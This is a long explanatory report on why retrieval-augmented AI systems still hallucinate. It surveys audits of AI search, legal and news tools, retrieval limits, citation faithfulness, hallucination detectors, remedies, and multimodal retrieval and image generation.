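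These results differ sharply from the 89% support that Xu and colleagues found, and the subject of health does not explain the difference. Health was the best-supported category in the spring audit, at 94.8% of claims, although that figure comes from only 74 Overviews. But Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited and counted vague support, while Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for the particular statement. The HealthBench questions are long and detailed, while most of the spring queries were a few words about sport or entertainment. Google may also have changed the system between April and September. Neither number is a general error rate for AI Overviews, because each depends heavily on the queries and the scoring method.

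### Were the health answers right?

Unlike the spring audit, this one also tested whether the Overviews were true. GPT-4.1 graded each Overview against the physicians' criteria, which award points for good content and deduct them for bad. In OpenAI's own validation data, this grader agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other.

Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, but they lost points for omissions as well as errors. On the accuracy criteria they earned 54.2%, and 89% of the points they lost there were for missing content rather than stated errors. On completeness they earned 21.6%, partly because the criteria were written for chatbot answers, which are longer.

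Two other measures come closer to an error rate, but their results differ. Of the Overviews graded on a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. For 2,065 Overviews, physicians had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of those Overviews made at least one. A typical example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The second measure is more convincing, because a grader told which mistake to look for is more likely to find it. However, its sample is selected, since physicians wrote such criteria for questions where they expected a dangerous mistake. The Overviews referred people to care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 emergency cases.

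Agnoli and colleagues then found no correlation (0.01) between an Overview's share of supported statements and its score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews that cited no source scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

The result shows that a user can't judge the accuracy of a health Overview by whether it has citations, but it doesn't establish that retrieval contributed nothing and Gemini answered from its weights. An Overview without citations may still have drawn on retrieved pages, and the uncited Overviews answered longer and riskier questions than the cited ones. A noisy measure of support would also weaken any correlation, and the team did find a small positive correlation of 0.06 on short questions. The team says that determining whether retrieval contributed would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without it.

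### How good were the sources?

A source's support for a claim is worth more when the source is reliable, and the two audits seem to disagree about whether Overviews cite more reliable sources than ordinary search results do. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Overviews had an average credibility score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in health Overviews scored slightly lower than ordinary results on four of six measures, such as whether the page names a qualified author or reviewer.

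Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared the Overviews with. The health audit used the top five ordinary results. When Xu and colleagues limited their comparison to the top five, the Overviews' advantage disappeared (0.734 against 0.740), and against the top three the Overviews were a little worse. The full first page scores badly because half of its links go to social and video sites, mostly further down the page. Overviews therefore draw on better sources than the full page does, and on sources of roughly the same quality as the links people are most likely to click.

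Overviews often cite different sources from those in the search results. In the spring audit, about 30% of the sites an Overview cited did not appear on the first page of results. In the health audit, Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on hospitals and government services.

### Legal research tools

Courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that language models invented. Legal database companies responded with tools that retrieve real cases before answering, and some advertised their tools as free of hallucinated citations.

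In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 legal questions to three commercial legal research tools and to GPT-4 without access to a legal database. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was legally wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. However, Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60% of the questions.

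Lexis+ AI also answered more of the questions accurately than Westlaw's tool, 65% compared with 42%. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI was right 79% of the time (65 of 82) and Westlaw's tool 56% (42 of 75). GPT-4 cannot have been right more than 57% of the time. Retrieval may therefore have led Westlaw's tool to give more incomplete answers without making its complete answers much more reliable.

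This audit compares the commercial tools with GPT-4 running without retrieval. The tools also differ from GPT-4 in their instructions, their other software and possibly their underlying models, so the gap between 43% and 17% is not the effect of retrieval alone. Lawyers did not answer the same questions, so the human error rate is unknown. The tests date from 2024, and the companies have since changed their products.

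Four-fifths of HalluHard's legal questions come from this audit. On the legal questions, search made no difference for GPT-5.2-thinking and helped Opus 4.5 less than it did in research or medicine. Many legal questions depend on which rule applies to a set of facts, and a search can return several real cases on the subject without clarifying which rule applies.

### Answers about the news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 31% of answers had serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information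 and invented details, affected 20%.

The 20% figure is the right one to compare with other measures of factual accuracy, because the 45% also includes faults in journalism that are not hallucinations, such as missing context and opinion presented as fact. Results also varied widely. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of the other products, mostly because of poor sourcing.

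An earlier BBC study of 100 news questions found significant problems in 51% of answers. The two studies differed in languages and assessors, so the drop from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of progress.

The study did not test the assistants without retrieval, but such a test would have had limited use for events after a model's knowledge cutoff. A comparison with people would be more informative. Journalists also misattribute quotations and get details wrong, and the study did not assess any human-written answers. The assessors worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants use, often on terms the organisations dislike. That is no reason to dismiss their findings, but mixing in unlabelled human answers would have shown how strict the assessors were.

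### The results side by side

The table gives failure rates, so lower is better. Only the rows with a figure in both of the last two columns give evidence about the effect of retrieval, though the legal row compares different systems. Rates cannot be compared across rows.

| Test | System | What counts as a failure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking | Wrong answer (truth) | 40% | At most 4.9% |
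| LongFact | GPT-5 | Incorrect claim (truth) | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| LongFact | o3 | Incorrect claim (truth) | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FreshQA, 2023 | GPT-4 | Answer with any false or outdated part (truth) | 71.4% | 24.4% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5.2-thinking | Mainly false reference or unsupported claim (support) | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mainly false reference or unsupported claim (support) | 60.0% | 30.2% |
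| ChatGPT prompts | gpt-5-thinking | Incorrect claim (truth) | Not reported | 4.5% |
| Trending searches | Google AI Overviews | Claim without support in the cited pages (support) | Not tested | 11.0% |
| Health questions | Google AI Overviews | Cited statement without support, corrected (support) | Not tested | 43.3% |
| Health questions with a named error to avoid | Google AI Overviews | Overview that makes such an error (truth) | Not tested | 22.2% |
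| Legal research | Lexis+ AI; Westlaw's tool | Wrong or wrongly sourced answer (both) | 43% (GPT-4) | 17%; 33% |
| News questions | Four assistants | Answer with a major accuracy problem (truth) | Not tested | 20% |

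## Why does a model still make errors with the sources in front of it?

A system that retrieves documents can still answer wrongly. The retriever may miss the right passage or return one that is incomplete or false. The model may also misuse a good passage, an error that a better search engine does not fix.

### Passages the retriever misses

Most retrievers represent each document and each question by a single fixed-length embedding. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that this restricts which groups of documents a search can return. Suppose an index holds $n$ documents and that, for every group of $k$ documents, some question should rank exactly that group at the top. Suppose also that each document in the group has to outscore every document outside it by at least $2\gamma$, so that small errors don't change the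 ranking.

Take two questions that call for different groups. Some document $i$ belongs only to the first group, and some document $j$ only to the second. The first question has to score $i$ above $j$, and the second has to do the opposite, so their embeddings can't be close together. If all embeddings have length 1, the two must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Only so many points fit on a sphere at that spacing, and the number depends on the number of dimensions, $d$. Comparing volumes gives

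$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

With a million documents, groups of ten and $\gamma=0.1$, an embedding needs at least 52 numbers.

Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short invented profiles that each list things a person likes. A question such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" has exactly two right profiles, and the 1,000 questions cover nearly every possible pair of 46 profiles. BM25, the keyword formula, scored almost perfectly. Embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into their top 100 results.

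The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain these failures, because the models have far more dimensions than it requires. When the team adjusted the vectors directly instead of computing them from text, 12 dimensions were enough to retrieve every pair from 46 documents. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed for the widest possible margin grows only in proportion to $k\log(n/k)$. For groups of ten ($k = 10$), increasing the number of documents ($n$) from a million to a billion raises that number by about 60%.

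The question encoder is a more likely cause. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document embeddings fixed and fitted an embedding for each test question to its correct documents. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these fitted embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents, while trained encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen encoder learned its training questions perfectly but retrieved only 6.8% of the correct documents for new questions, although all of those documents had appeared in training.

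The 95% is an optimistic upper limit because the calculation started from the right answers. It shows that the stored embeddings are rarely the obstacle, but it may not be possible to train an encoder that reaches 95%.

Multi-vector retrievers avoid much of the problem by keeping an embedding for every token of a passage. In the same experiments, a fine-tuned one retrieved 99.8% of the right documents for new LIMIT questions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs tasks for which single embeddings would have to be exponentially large, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size are enough. However, storage grows with the number of tokens, and scoring takes more computation (*NeoMME*, 2026).

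Keyword search takes less compute but depends heavily on exact wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in a small version of LIMIT with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a keyword method, fell by 89% and that of a Qwen embedding model fell by 39%.

### Passages that fall short

When the retriever misses the right passage, it usually still gives the model something, often a page on the right subject that lacks the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a reader could draw a definite, plausible answer from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Checking whether a context is sufficient doesn't require knowing the right answer,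 so software can do it while a system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human ones on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

The table shows how four models from 2024 did on such human-labelled examples, of which 55% had sufficient context:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context | Right, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
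| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% | 62% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 37% | 54% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 35% | 56% | 10% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never answered wrongly when the passage contained the answer, but it did so more than a third of the time when the passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o's error rate was about the same in both conditions. Only about 50 questions had insufficient context, so small differences between models are not reliable.

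Retrieved text in the input seems to make some models more likely to answer. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and 18.6% with it, while GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini's drop is partly desirable, because many of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

A system should not decline every time the context is insufficient, because the best of these models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly on larger benchmarks. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess. In others, the model combined a fact from the passage with what it had learned in training.

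### When the document and the model disagree

Retrieved text can contain enough information to answer a question and still be wrong, like the outdated encyclopaedia page that names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host. Anyone who can edit a page that a system retrieves can also plant a false answer there.

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow either one. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this by altering facts in documents, such as drug doses, and giving them to models that had answered correctly without them. The models replaced their correct answer with the document's false one more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to do so when the altered value was far from the truth, or when they had given their original answer a high probability.

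A model can also favour its parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, over the sources in front of it. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models readily accepted a single coherent document that contradicted what they had learned. But when the input contained evidence on both sides, the models favoured the side that matched their parametric knowledge.

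A developer could instruct a model to always follow the document. This works when a country has elected a new president since the model's knowledge cutoff, but fails when the page is older than the model's training data and out of date. Telling the model to rely on its training instead fails in the first case and works in the second. Dates help in both cases if the page has one and the model knows roughly when its own knowledge ends. They don't help with a recent page that has a typo in a dose. An implausible value is a useful warning of such errors, which may be why the models in *ClashEval* resisted extreme changes more often. The same caution would lead a model to reject a surprising result that is true.

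### A true answer with the wrong source

Suppose a visitor asks the railway museum's chatbot for some facts about the Glenfinnan viaduct, and it retrieves one passage: "The viaduct at Glenfinnan carries a single line of rails." The model replies that the viaduct carries one track, has 21 arches and opened in 1901, and cites the passage for the whole sentence.

| Claim | True? | In the cited passage? | Probable origin |
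|---|---|---|---|
| It carries one track | Yes | Yes | The passage |
| It has 21 arches | Yes | No | The model's weights |
| It opened in 1901 | Yes | No | The model's weights |

The answer has no factual errors, but two of its three claims are unfaithful to the source. The citation would pass a check that the page exists and is relevant, because it links to a real page about the right viaduct. The sentence would look just as trustworthy if the model had instead given 1897, the year work on the viaduct began.

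A misplaced citation can also point to a page that contradicts the claim. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) give an example in *FACTUM*, where a model states the correct adult dose of a medicine, 100 mg, but cites a document that gives 10 mg. They had two small Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents each and used a larger model to judge the citations. The cited document did not support the claim in 31% of the 3-billion-parameter model's citations and 19% of the 8-billion-parameter model's.

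### Copying and recall inside the model

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) traces unfaithful answers to two kinds of component. Some attention heads copy information from the passage into the text the model is writing. Feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, add knowledge stored in the weights. On this account, hallucinations arise when the model loses the copied information as it writes and certain feed-forward networks in the later layers add too much stored knowledge.

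The team measured both in Llama-2-7B. For each attention head, an external context score $E$ compares the passage tokens that the head attended to most with the token being written. For each feed-forward network, a parametric knowledge score $P$ measures how much the network changes the model's provisional prediction of the next word. The detector combines the scores of the components most associated with hallucination:

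$$H=\alpha\sum P-\beta\sum E$$

A high $H$ suggests that the answer came from the model's weights instead of the passage. In the viaduct answer, $H$ should be low for "one track" and high for "1901".

The average context score was higher in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Sun and colleagues also added noise to the attention of the copying heads and, separately, amplified the feed-forward networks. Each change made faithful responses less probable, and by more than the same change to other components did. This is good evidence that faithful answers depend on these components, but weaker evidence that most hallucinations start there, because damaging a part the model needs will cause errors whatever usually causes them.

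### Do the signals hold for other models?

Most of the detectors were tested on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses, from six models, in which people marked the unsupported words. ReDeEP's best scores on it were 0.75 for Llama-2-7B and 0.82 for Llama-2-13B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

It did much worse on citations. Dassen and colleagues applied its two scores to the 8-billion-parameter model's citations and got between 0.54 and 0.61, depending on the classifier. The perplexity of the model's own text, a much simpler signal, scored 0.67, and their own detector scored 0.74.

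They also found that feed-forward networks contributed more strongly to correct citations than to wrong ones, which seems to be the opposite of what Sun and colleagues reported. However, one team measured the size of a network's contribution, while the other measured its effect on the predicted word. The result still makes sense, because a model that has already learned the right dose is better placed to identify the document that states it, so strong recall is not necessarily a warning sign.

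Dassen and colleagues also argue that the pattern changes with model size. For correct citations, the attention and feed-forward contributions pointed in similar directions in the smaller model but were less aligned in the larger one. Only the best of three classifiers showed this difference, while the other two showed the smaller model's pattern in the larger model too. The data also included only 107 wrong citations, so the claim needs more support.

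Evidence from other detectors also suggests that signals of hallucination depend on the model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score appears to be less informative about text that a different model wrote. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) used a simpler signal, how closely each sentence of an answer resembles the retrieved passages. On average, faithful answers scored higher for three Llama-2 models, but hallucinated answers scored higher for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop's keys, closely followed the wording of the passages but added something they didn't contain.

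The reversal is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak. GPT-4 hallucinated in only about 4% of its responses, which implies roughly six cases in the test set, and the signal was close to chance overall, at 0.56.

Some signals do carry over. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) had separate models read the finished answers, and all seven scored between 0.81 and 0.84 across RAGTruth's six writers. Their sizes differed eighteenfold, yet this made little difference. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, also use a separate reader, which processes the same answer with and without the retrieved documents. For each token $i$ they compute

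$$\Delta h_i=h_i^{\text{with}}-h_i^{\text{without}}$$

where $h_i$ is the reader's internal representation of that token. The documents should change how the reader represents "one track" more than how it represents "1901". A correction allows for words that draw on the documents only through an earlier part of the answer. The method beat five others at locating unsupported words on two datasets, and it works on answers from commercial models whose internal activity is hidden.

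ReDeEP therefore seems to describe a real failure in the Llama models it examined, but not a general rule that recall is harmful and copying is safe. The better detectors also have access to the passages. The detector in *RAGognizer* (2026) scored 0.94 on questions whose documents contradicted what the model had learned in training, and 0.69 with no documents.

### Does the position of a passage matter?

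In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo questions and gave it 20 documents for each, one of which contained the answer. The model got about 76% of the questions right when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was tenth. It got 56% with no documents, so providing them did not help when the answer was in the middle.

Leading models have largely stopped missing facts in the middle of a long input when the text states them outright. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, all 46 profiles from the small version of LIMIT and all 1,000 questions. It answered every question correctly in a single response, which it could not have done if it had ignored the profiles in the middle. Smaller models can still miss facts planted in a long input, as the Engram experiments showed.

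Forty-six short profiles also contain far fewer than a million tokens, and looking up who likes pizza is easier than combining clauses from different parts of a contract. Placing the best passages at the start or end of the input is an easy precaution, but it works only if the retriever or reranker has identified them correctly.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to train the model on both relevant and irrelevant passages, so that it learns to ignore the irrelevant ones. Yoran and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, found that 1,000 examples were enough to do this without harming performance on relevant ones. They also found that filtering out passages that did not appear to support an answer prevented the damage from irrelevant text, but discarded useful passages too.

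Teaching a model to decline when the passages fall short is harder. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved text, in one version replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know" where the context was insufficient. On questions that combine several facts, the results were:

| Version of the model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
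| Retrieval, no fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Retrieval, fine-tuned on answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| Retrieval, fine-tuned with some "I don't know" | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

The last version declined to answer less often and made more errors than the model without fine-tuning. This may be partly because the team kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers, which favours a model that rarely declines.

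Deciding outside the model whether to answer worked better. The team combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence to withhold answers that were likely to be wrong. Among the questions still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%, though for one model on one dataset, adding the sufficiency label was no better than using confidence alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% on one dataset, but the system left about 30 of every 100 questions unanswered at that setting. The method also requires a second model, with 24 billion parameters, to read the passages each time.

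Checking each claim separately allows an error to be removed without discarding the rest of the answer. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that matches every name, number and noun phrase in an answer with the retrieved text. It then repeats the match after removing the strongest piece of evidence or changing the punctuation, because accidental matches tend to disappear after such changes. The method scored 0.88 with Llama-2-13B. It should flag "1901" in the viaduct answer, but it is less suited to a sentence that names the right things but states the wrong relation between them.

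False alarms are the main drawback of automatic checks. At the rates Dassen and colleagues report for the larger Llama model, about 19 of every 100 citations would be bad. Their detector would catch 13 of these but also flag about 26 good ones. A language model that compares each claim with the passages may be more accurate, but it takes longer because it has to reread the passages for every claim.

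A system can also revise its draft. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) had a model write a biography, write questions to check its claims, answer them separately and then revise the text. They used no retrieval, but the procedure is the same when the answers come from documents. The share of facts that were supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Revision therefore cut about four unsupported facts and half a supported one from the average biography, and it took several extra rounds of generation.

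The quickest way to revise the viaduct answer is to delete the arches and the date, but the visitor would then miss two true facts. A second search might find sources for both, though the visitor would have to wait longer.

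## How far does retrieval help with images and sound?

To answer a question about a photograph, a model has to recognise what the picture shows and know the relevant fact about it. Retrieval can supply the fact, but it can't by itself correct a recognition error, and a model that misidentifies the subject retrieves the wrong page.

Suppose a tourist photographs Blackpool Tower and asks a model what year it opened. If the model recognises the tower, it can search for the name and answer 1894, even if it never learned the date. If it mistakes the tower for the Eiffel Tower, which inspired the design, the search returns an accurate page about the wrong building and the model answers 1889. A checker that only compares the answer with the page will miss the error. If the tourist asks how many flags are flying in the photograph, the answer is only in the image, so retrieval cannot correct a model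 that invents a flag because of an ambiguous patch of sky or its language prior.

### Searching with a picture

CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, shares its embedding space with a matching text encoder. Each step of their joint training takes a batch of pictures with their captions. With $u_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$ and $v_j$ for that of caption $j$, the loss for picture $i$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

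where $\tau$ is a temperature setting. A second term does the same for each caption. Lowering the loss moves a picture towards its own caption and away from the others in the batch. Afterwards, a photograph can serve as the query for an index of pictures, of text, or of both.

Two large sets of questions test this kind of search. According to *ReAG* (2025), Encyclopedic-VQA has 221,000 question–answer pairs about 16,700 specific subjects, and InfoSeek has about 1.3 million linked to some 11,000 Wikipedia pages. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MG2-RAG*, measured how often the top search result was the right one, using a large successor to CLIP:

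| Query | Searched | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the question | Text | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Words of the question | Pictures | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Photograph | Pictures | 30.0% | 47.2% |
| Photograph | Text | 42.0% | 56.5% |

The question's words are nearly useless for retrieval, because "What year did this open?" fits thousands of buildings. Whether it is better to match the photograph against pictures or text depends on the encoder. With an older CLIP model, matching it against pictures worked better on both datasets.

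A system can also have the model write a caption and use it as the search query. A caption such as "a tall iron tower on a seafront" narrows the search, but several towers fit it. Naming the tower makes the search much more precise if the model gets the name right, but a wrong name is much more damaging than a vague description.

### From the right page to the right answer

*Learning to Search* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these strategies using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The paper's system, DBAgent, lets the model choose at each step whether to answer, write a caption, search with the picture or search with words.

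| Strategy | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 20.3% | 23.7% |
| Always search with the picture | 22.5% | 27.7% |
| Always search with a caption | 24.7% | 30.5% |
| DBAgent, no extra training | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| DBAgent, trained on example searches | 45.2% | 48.7% |

The tools made little difference until the model learned to use them. But the training examples came from the same two question sets, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of question.

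DBAgent answered 70.4% of questions correctly when it found the right article and 11.4% when it didn't. Given the correct page, it scored 80.9% on the Encyclopedic-VQA questions that need a single page, compared with 46.0% using its own searches. On InfoSeek, the correct page raised accuracy only to 62.1%, so many errors there have causes other than search.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the index. When Chen and colleagues enlarged theirs from 10,000 pages to 100,000, accuracy on InfoSeek fell from 63.3% to 48.7%. InfoSeek's full collection covers about 6 million entities, but researchers commonly test with 100,000 pages, so published scores probably overstate how accurate these systems would be on the full collection.

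### Knowing the name, or seeing the evidence

A test from November 2026 separates recognition from knowledge more cleanly. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, wrote 30,000 questions of three kinds. One kind picks out something in the photograph by its appearance and asks for a fact about it. Another asks about a detail that is visible only in some other picture, such as what a person wore at a particular event. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on those two kinds:

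| Question | Photograph only | Plus the name | Plus the exact evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about something in the photograph | 60.2% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Detail visible only in another picture | 57.0% | 57.5% | 86.4% |

For the first kind, the model lacked the name but could usually supply the fact once it had the name, and adding a document then helped almost not at all. For the second kind, the name did not help, and the model needed the other picture.

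Actual retrieval recovered little of this. Across all three kinds of question, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.1% with no help, 57.4% with a single search, 61.9% when a second model planned several searches, and 89.9% with the exact evidence. GPT-5.4 gained more, rising from 37.5% to 52.2%, still 36 points below its score with the exact evidence. The index used an old CLIP encoder for its pictures, and a better encoder might close some of the gap.

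Searching for the wrong kind of evidence can be worse than not searching. On the questions about other pictures, an open Qwen model scored 53.2% without search, 62.2% with a full set of web tools, and 30.8% with all of those tools except the one for finding images.

Reference pictures can help with recognition itself, at least for people. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *MRAG-Bench*, asked 1,353 multiple-choice questions about things that are hard to recognise, such as a car seen from above or an object partly hidden. People and models answered with no extra pictures, with pictures from a search, and with correct ones chosen by hand:

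| | No extra pictures | Retrieved pictures | Correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.5% | 61.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 69.0% | 74.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 53.3% | 50.1% | 59.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 49.7% | 41.8% | 56.3% |

People started far behind GPT-4o, presumably because few know many car models or flowers, but they could match one picture against another. Nine of the ten open models got worse with retrieved pictures. These models are all at least two years old, and newer ones may compare pictures better.

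### Recent events

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge*, built the LiveVQA benchmark from news, videos and research papers that appeared between April 2024 and May 2025. On the news photographs, GPT-4.1 identified the person, place or event 27% of the time without search, 25% with text search and 42% with a system that could also search by image. On harder questions about the story behind the photograph, the figures were about 5%, 4% and 27%. Text search didn't help when the model couldn't identify what the photograph showed. The scores without search are low partly because the team removed questions that half of a group of leading models could answer.

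Current models do much better. In *Neos*, He, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools to search for text and images, open pages and crop pictures. Its accuracy on LiveVQA rose from 73.0% to 94.0%, and its average over ten tests rose from 43.9% to 72.1%. The 73.0% without search probably reflects newer training data more than better image recognition, since events from early 2025 are no longer recent for a model from late 2026. The two teams may also have used different subsets of the questions.

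Much of the benefit can come from reverse image search, which finds web pages that show the same picture or a similar one. On SimpleVQA, a set of short factual questions about images, He and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 55.3% without tools, 71.7% with all the tools, and 58.0% with all except reverse image search.

Retrieval may be less useful for everyday photographs, such as a tourist's own snapshots, because no captioned copy of them is on the web. With a news photograph, a search can find the same picture next to a caption that names its subject.

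All of these tests also report only accuracy. They show that retrieval produces more right answers about images, but not how many of the remaining failures are hallucinations.

### Ignoring a lookalike

A picture search returns images that look similar, whether or not they show the same thing. In *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly placed a plant in the mint family on its own, but answered "the horehound family" after a search brought up horehound. Horehound belongs to the mint family, so the search result was consistent with the correct answer, but the model misused it.

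Their remedy is a small classifier that predicts whether the search results will help. The model processes the question once with the photograph alone and once with a screenshot of the search results added. From each run, the classifier takes the model's internal representation of the text at the last step and an average of its representation of the image. It then predicts whether the model will be right in both runs, in neither, only with the search results, or only without them. The system can be set to use the search results only when they seem necessary (the cautious setting) or to drop them only when they seem harmful (the liberal one).

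Compared with always using the search results, the classifier raised the accuracy of Idefics2-8B, an open model, from 17.2% to 20.3% on InfoSeek. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that rely more on common sense, always using the results had lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 56.7%, and the classifier raised it to 60.1%. These were the best cases, and six of the nine gains across three models and three question sets were below one point. The method also saves no time, because it must run the search before deciding whether to ignore the results.

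### A graph of words and picture parts

Dai and colleagues try to improve the search itself. Their software picks out names in each article and uses an image-segmentation model to find the matching regions in the article's pictures. It combines each name and its regions into one node of a graph, then links that node to the passages and pictures it came from and to grammatically connected names.

A query first gives a starting score $r_0$ to the nodes that resemble it. The scores then spread along the links:

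$$r_{\ell+1}=\alpha W r_\ell+(1-\alpha)\,r_0$$

$W$ holds the link strengths, and $\alpha$ sets how far the scores spread from the starting nodes. For example, a photograph of Blackpool Tower could match the tower in an article's picture, and the score would spread from there to the passage that gives the tower's opening date.

With this system, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 40.3% without retrieval to 60.3% on Encyclopedic-VQA, and from 29.3% to 39.3% on InfoSeek. EchoSight, an earlier system that searches article text with the photograph, scored 0.5 points lower on Encyclopedic-VQA and 2.2 points lower on InfoSeek when both systems used the same language model. Most of the 20-point gain on Encyclopedic-VQA therefore seems to come from using any reasonably good retrieval system, with the graph adding a little.

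### Drawing from reference pictures

An image generator trained on few pictures of a subject can use a retrieved picture as a reference. Two systems from 2022 established this approach. RA-CM3, by Yasunaga and colleagues, placed retrieved pictures and captions before the request in the generator's input. Google's Re-Imagen fed them to a diffusion model while the model removed noise from the image. Human raters found that Re-Imagen improved faithfulness most on less common subjects.

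Both searched a fixed collection. Newer systems add a search agent that reads about the subject on the web, chooses reference pictures and rewrites the request before the generator receives it. *Gen-Searcher* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained such an agent with 8 billion parameters and tested it on KnowGen, the paper's own set of 630 prompts that require outside knowledge. The agent raised the score of the open generator Qwen-Image by about 16 points, but raised the score of Google's Nano Banana Pro by only about 3.

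It also raised Qwen-Image's score on WISE, the test of indirect prompts, from 0.62 to 0.77. This is weak evidence that search helps, because prompts rewritten by GPT-4o had raised the score more without any search.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, provide a better test, because its subjects were too new for the generators to have learned. Its 500 prompts come from news of July 2026 and ask for things like a football club's new kit. Each picture's score depends mainly on whether the subject matches a real photograph. All three rows use Nano Banana Pro as the generator:

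| Search agent | Correct reference found | Score of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in the SCOPE framework | 51.5% | 47.6 |
| Ranger-8B | 67.2% | 58.9 |

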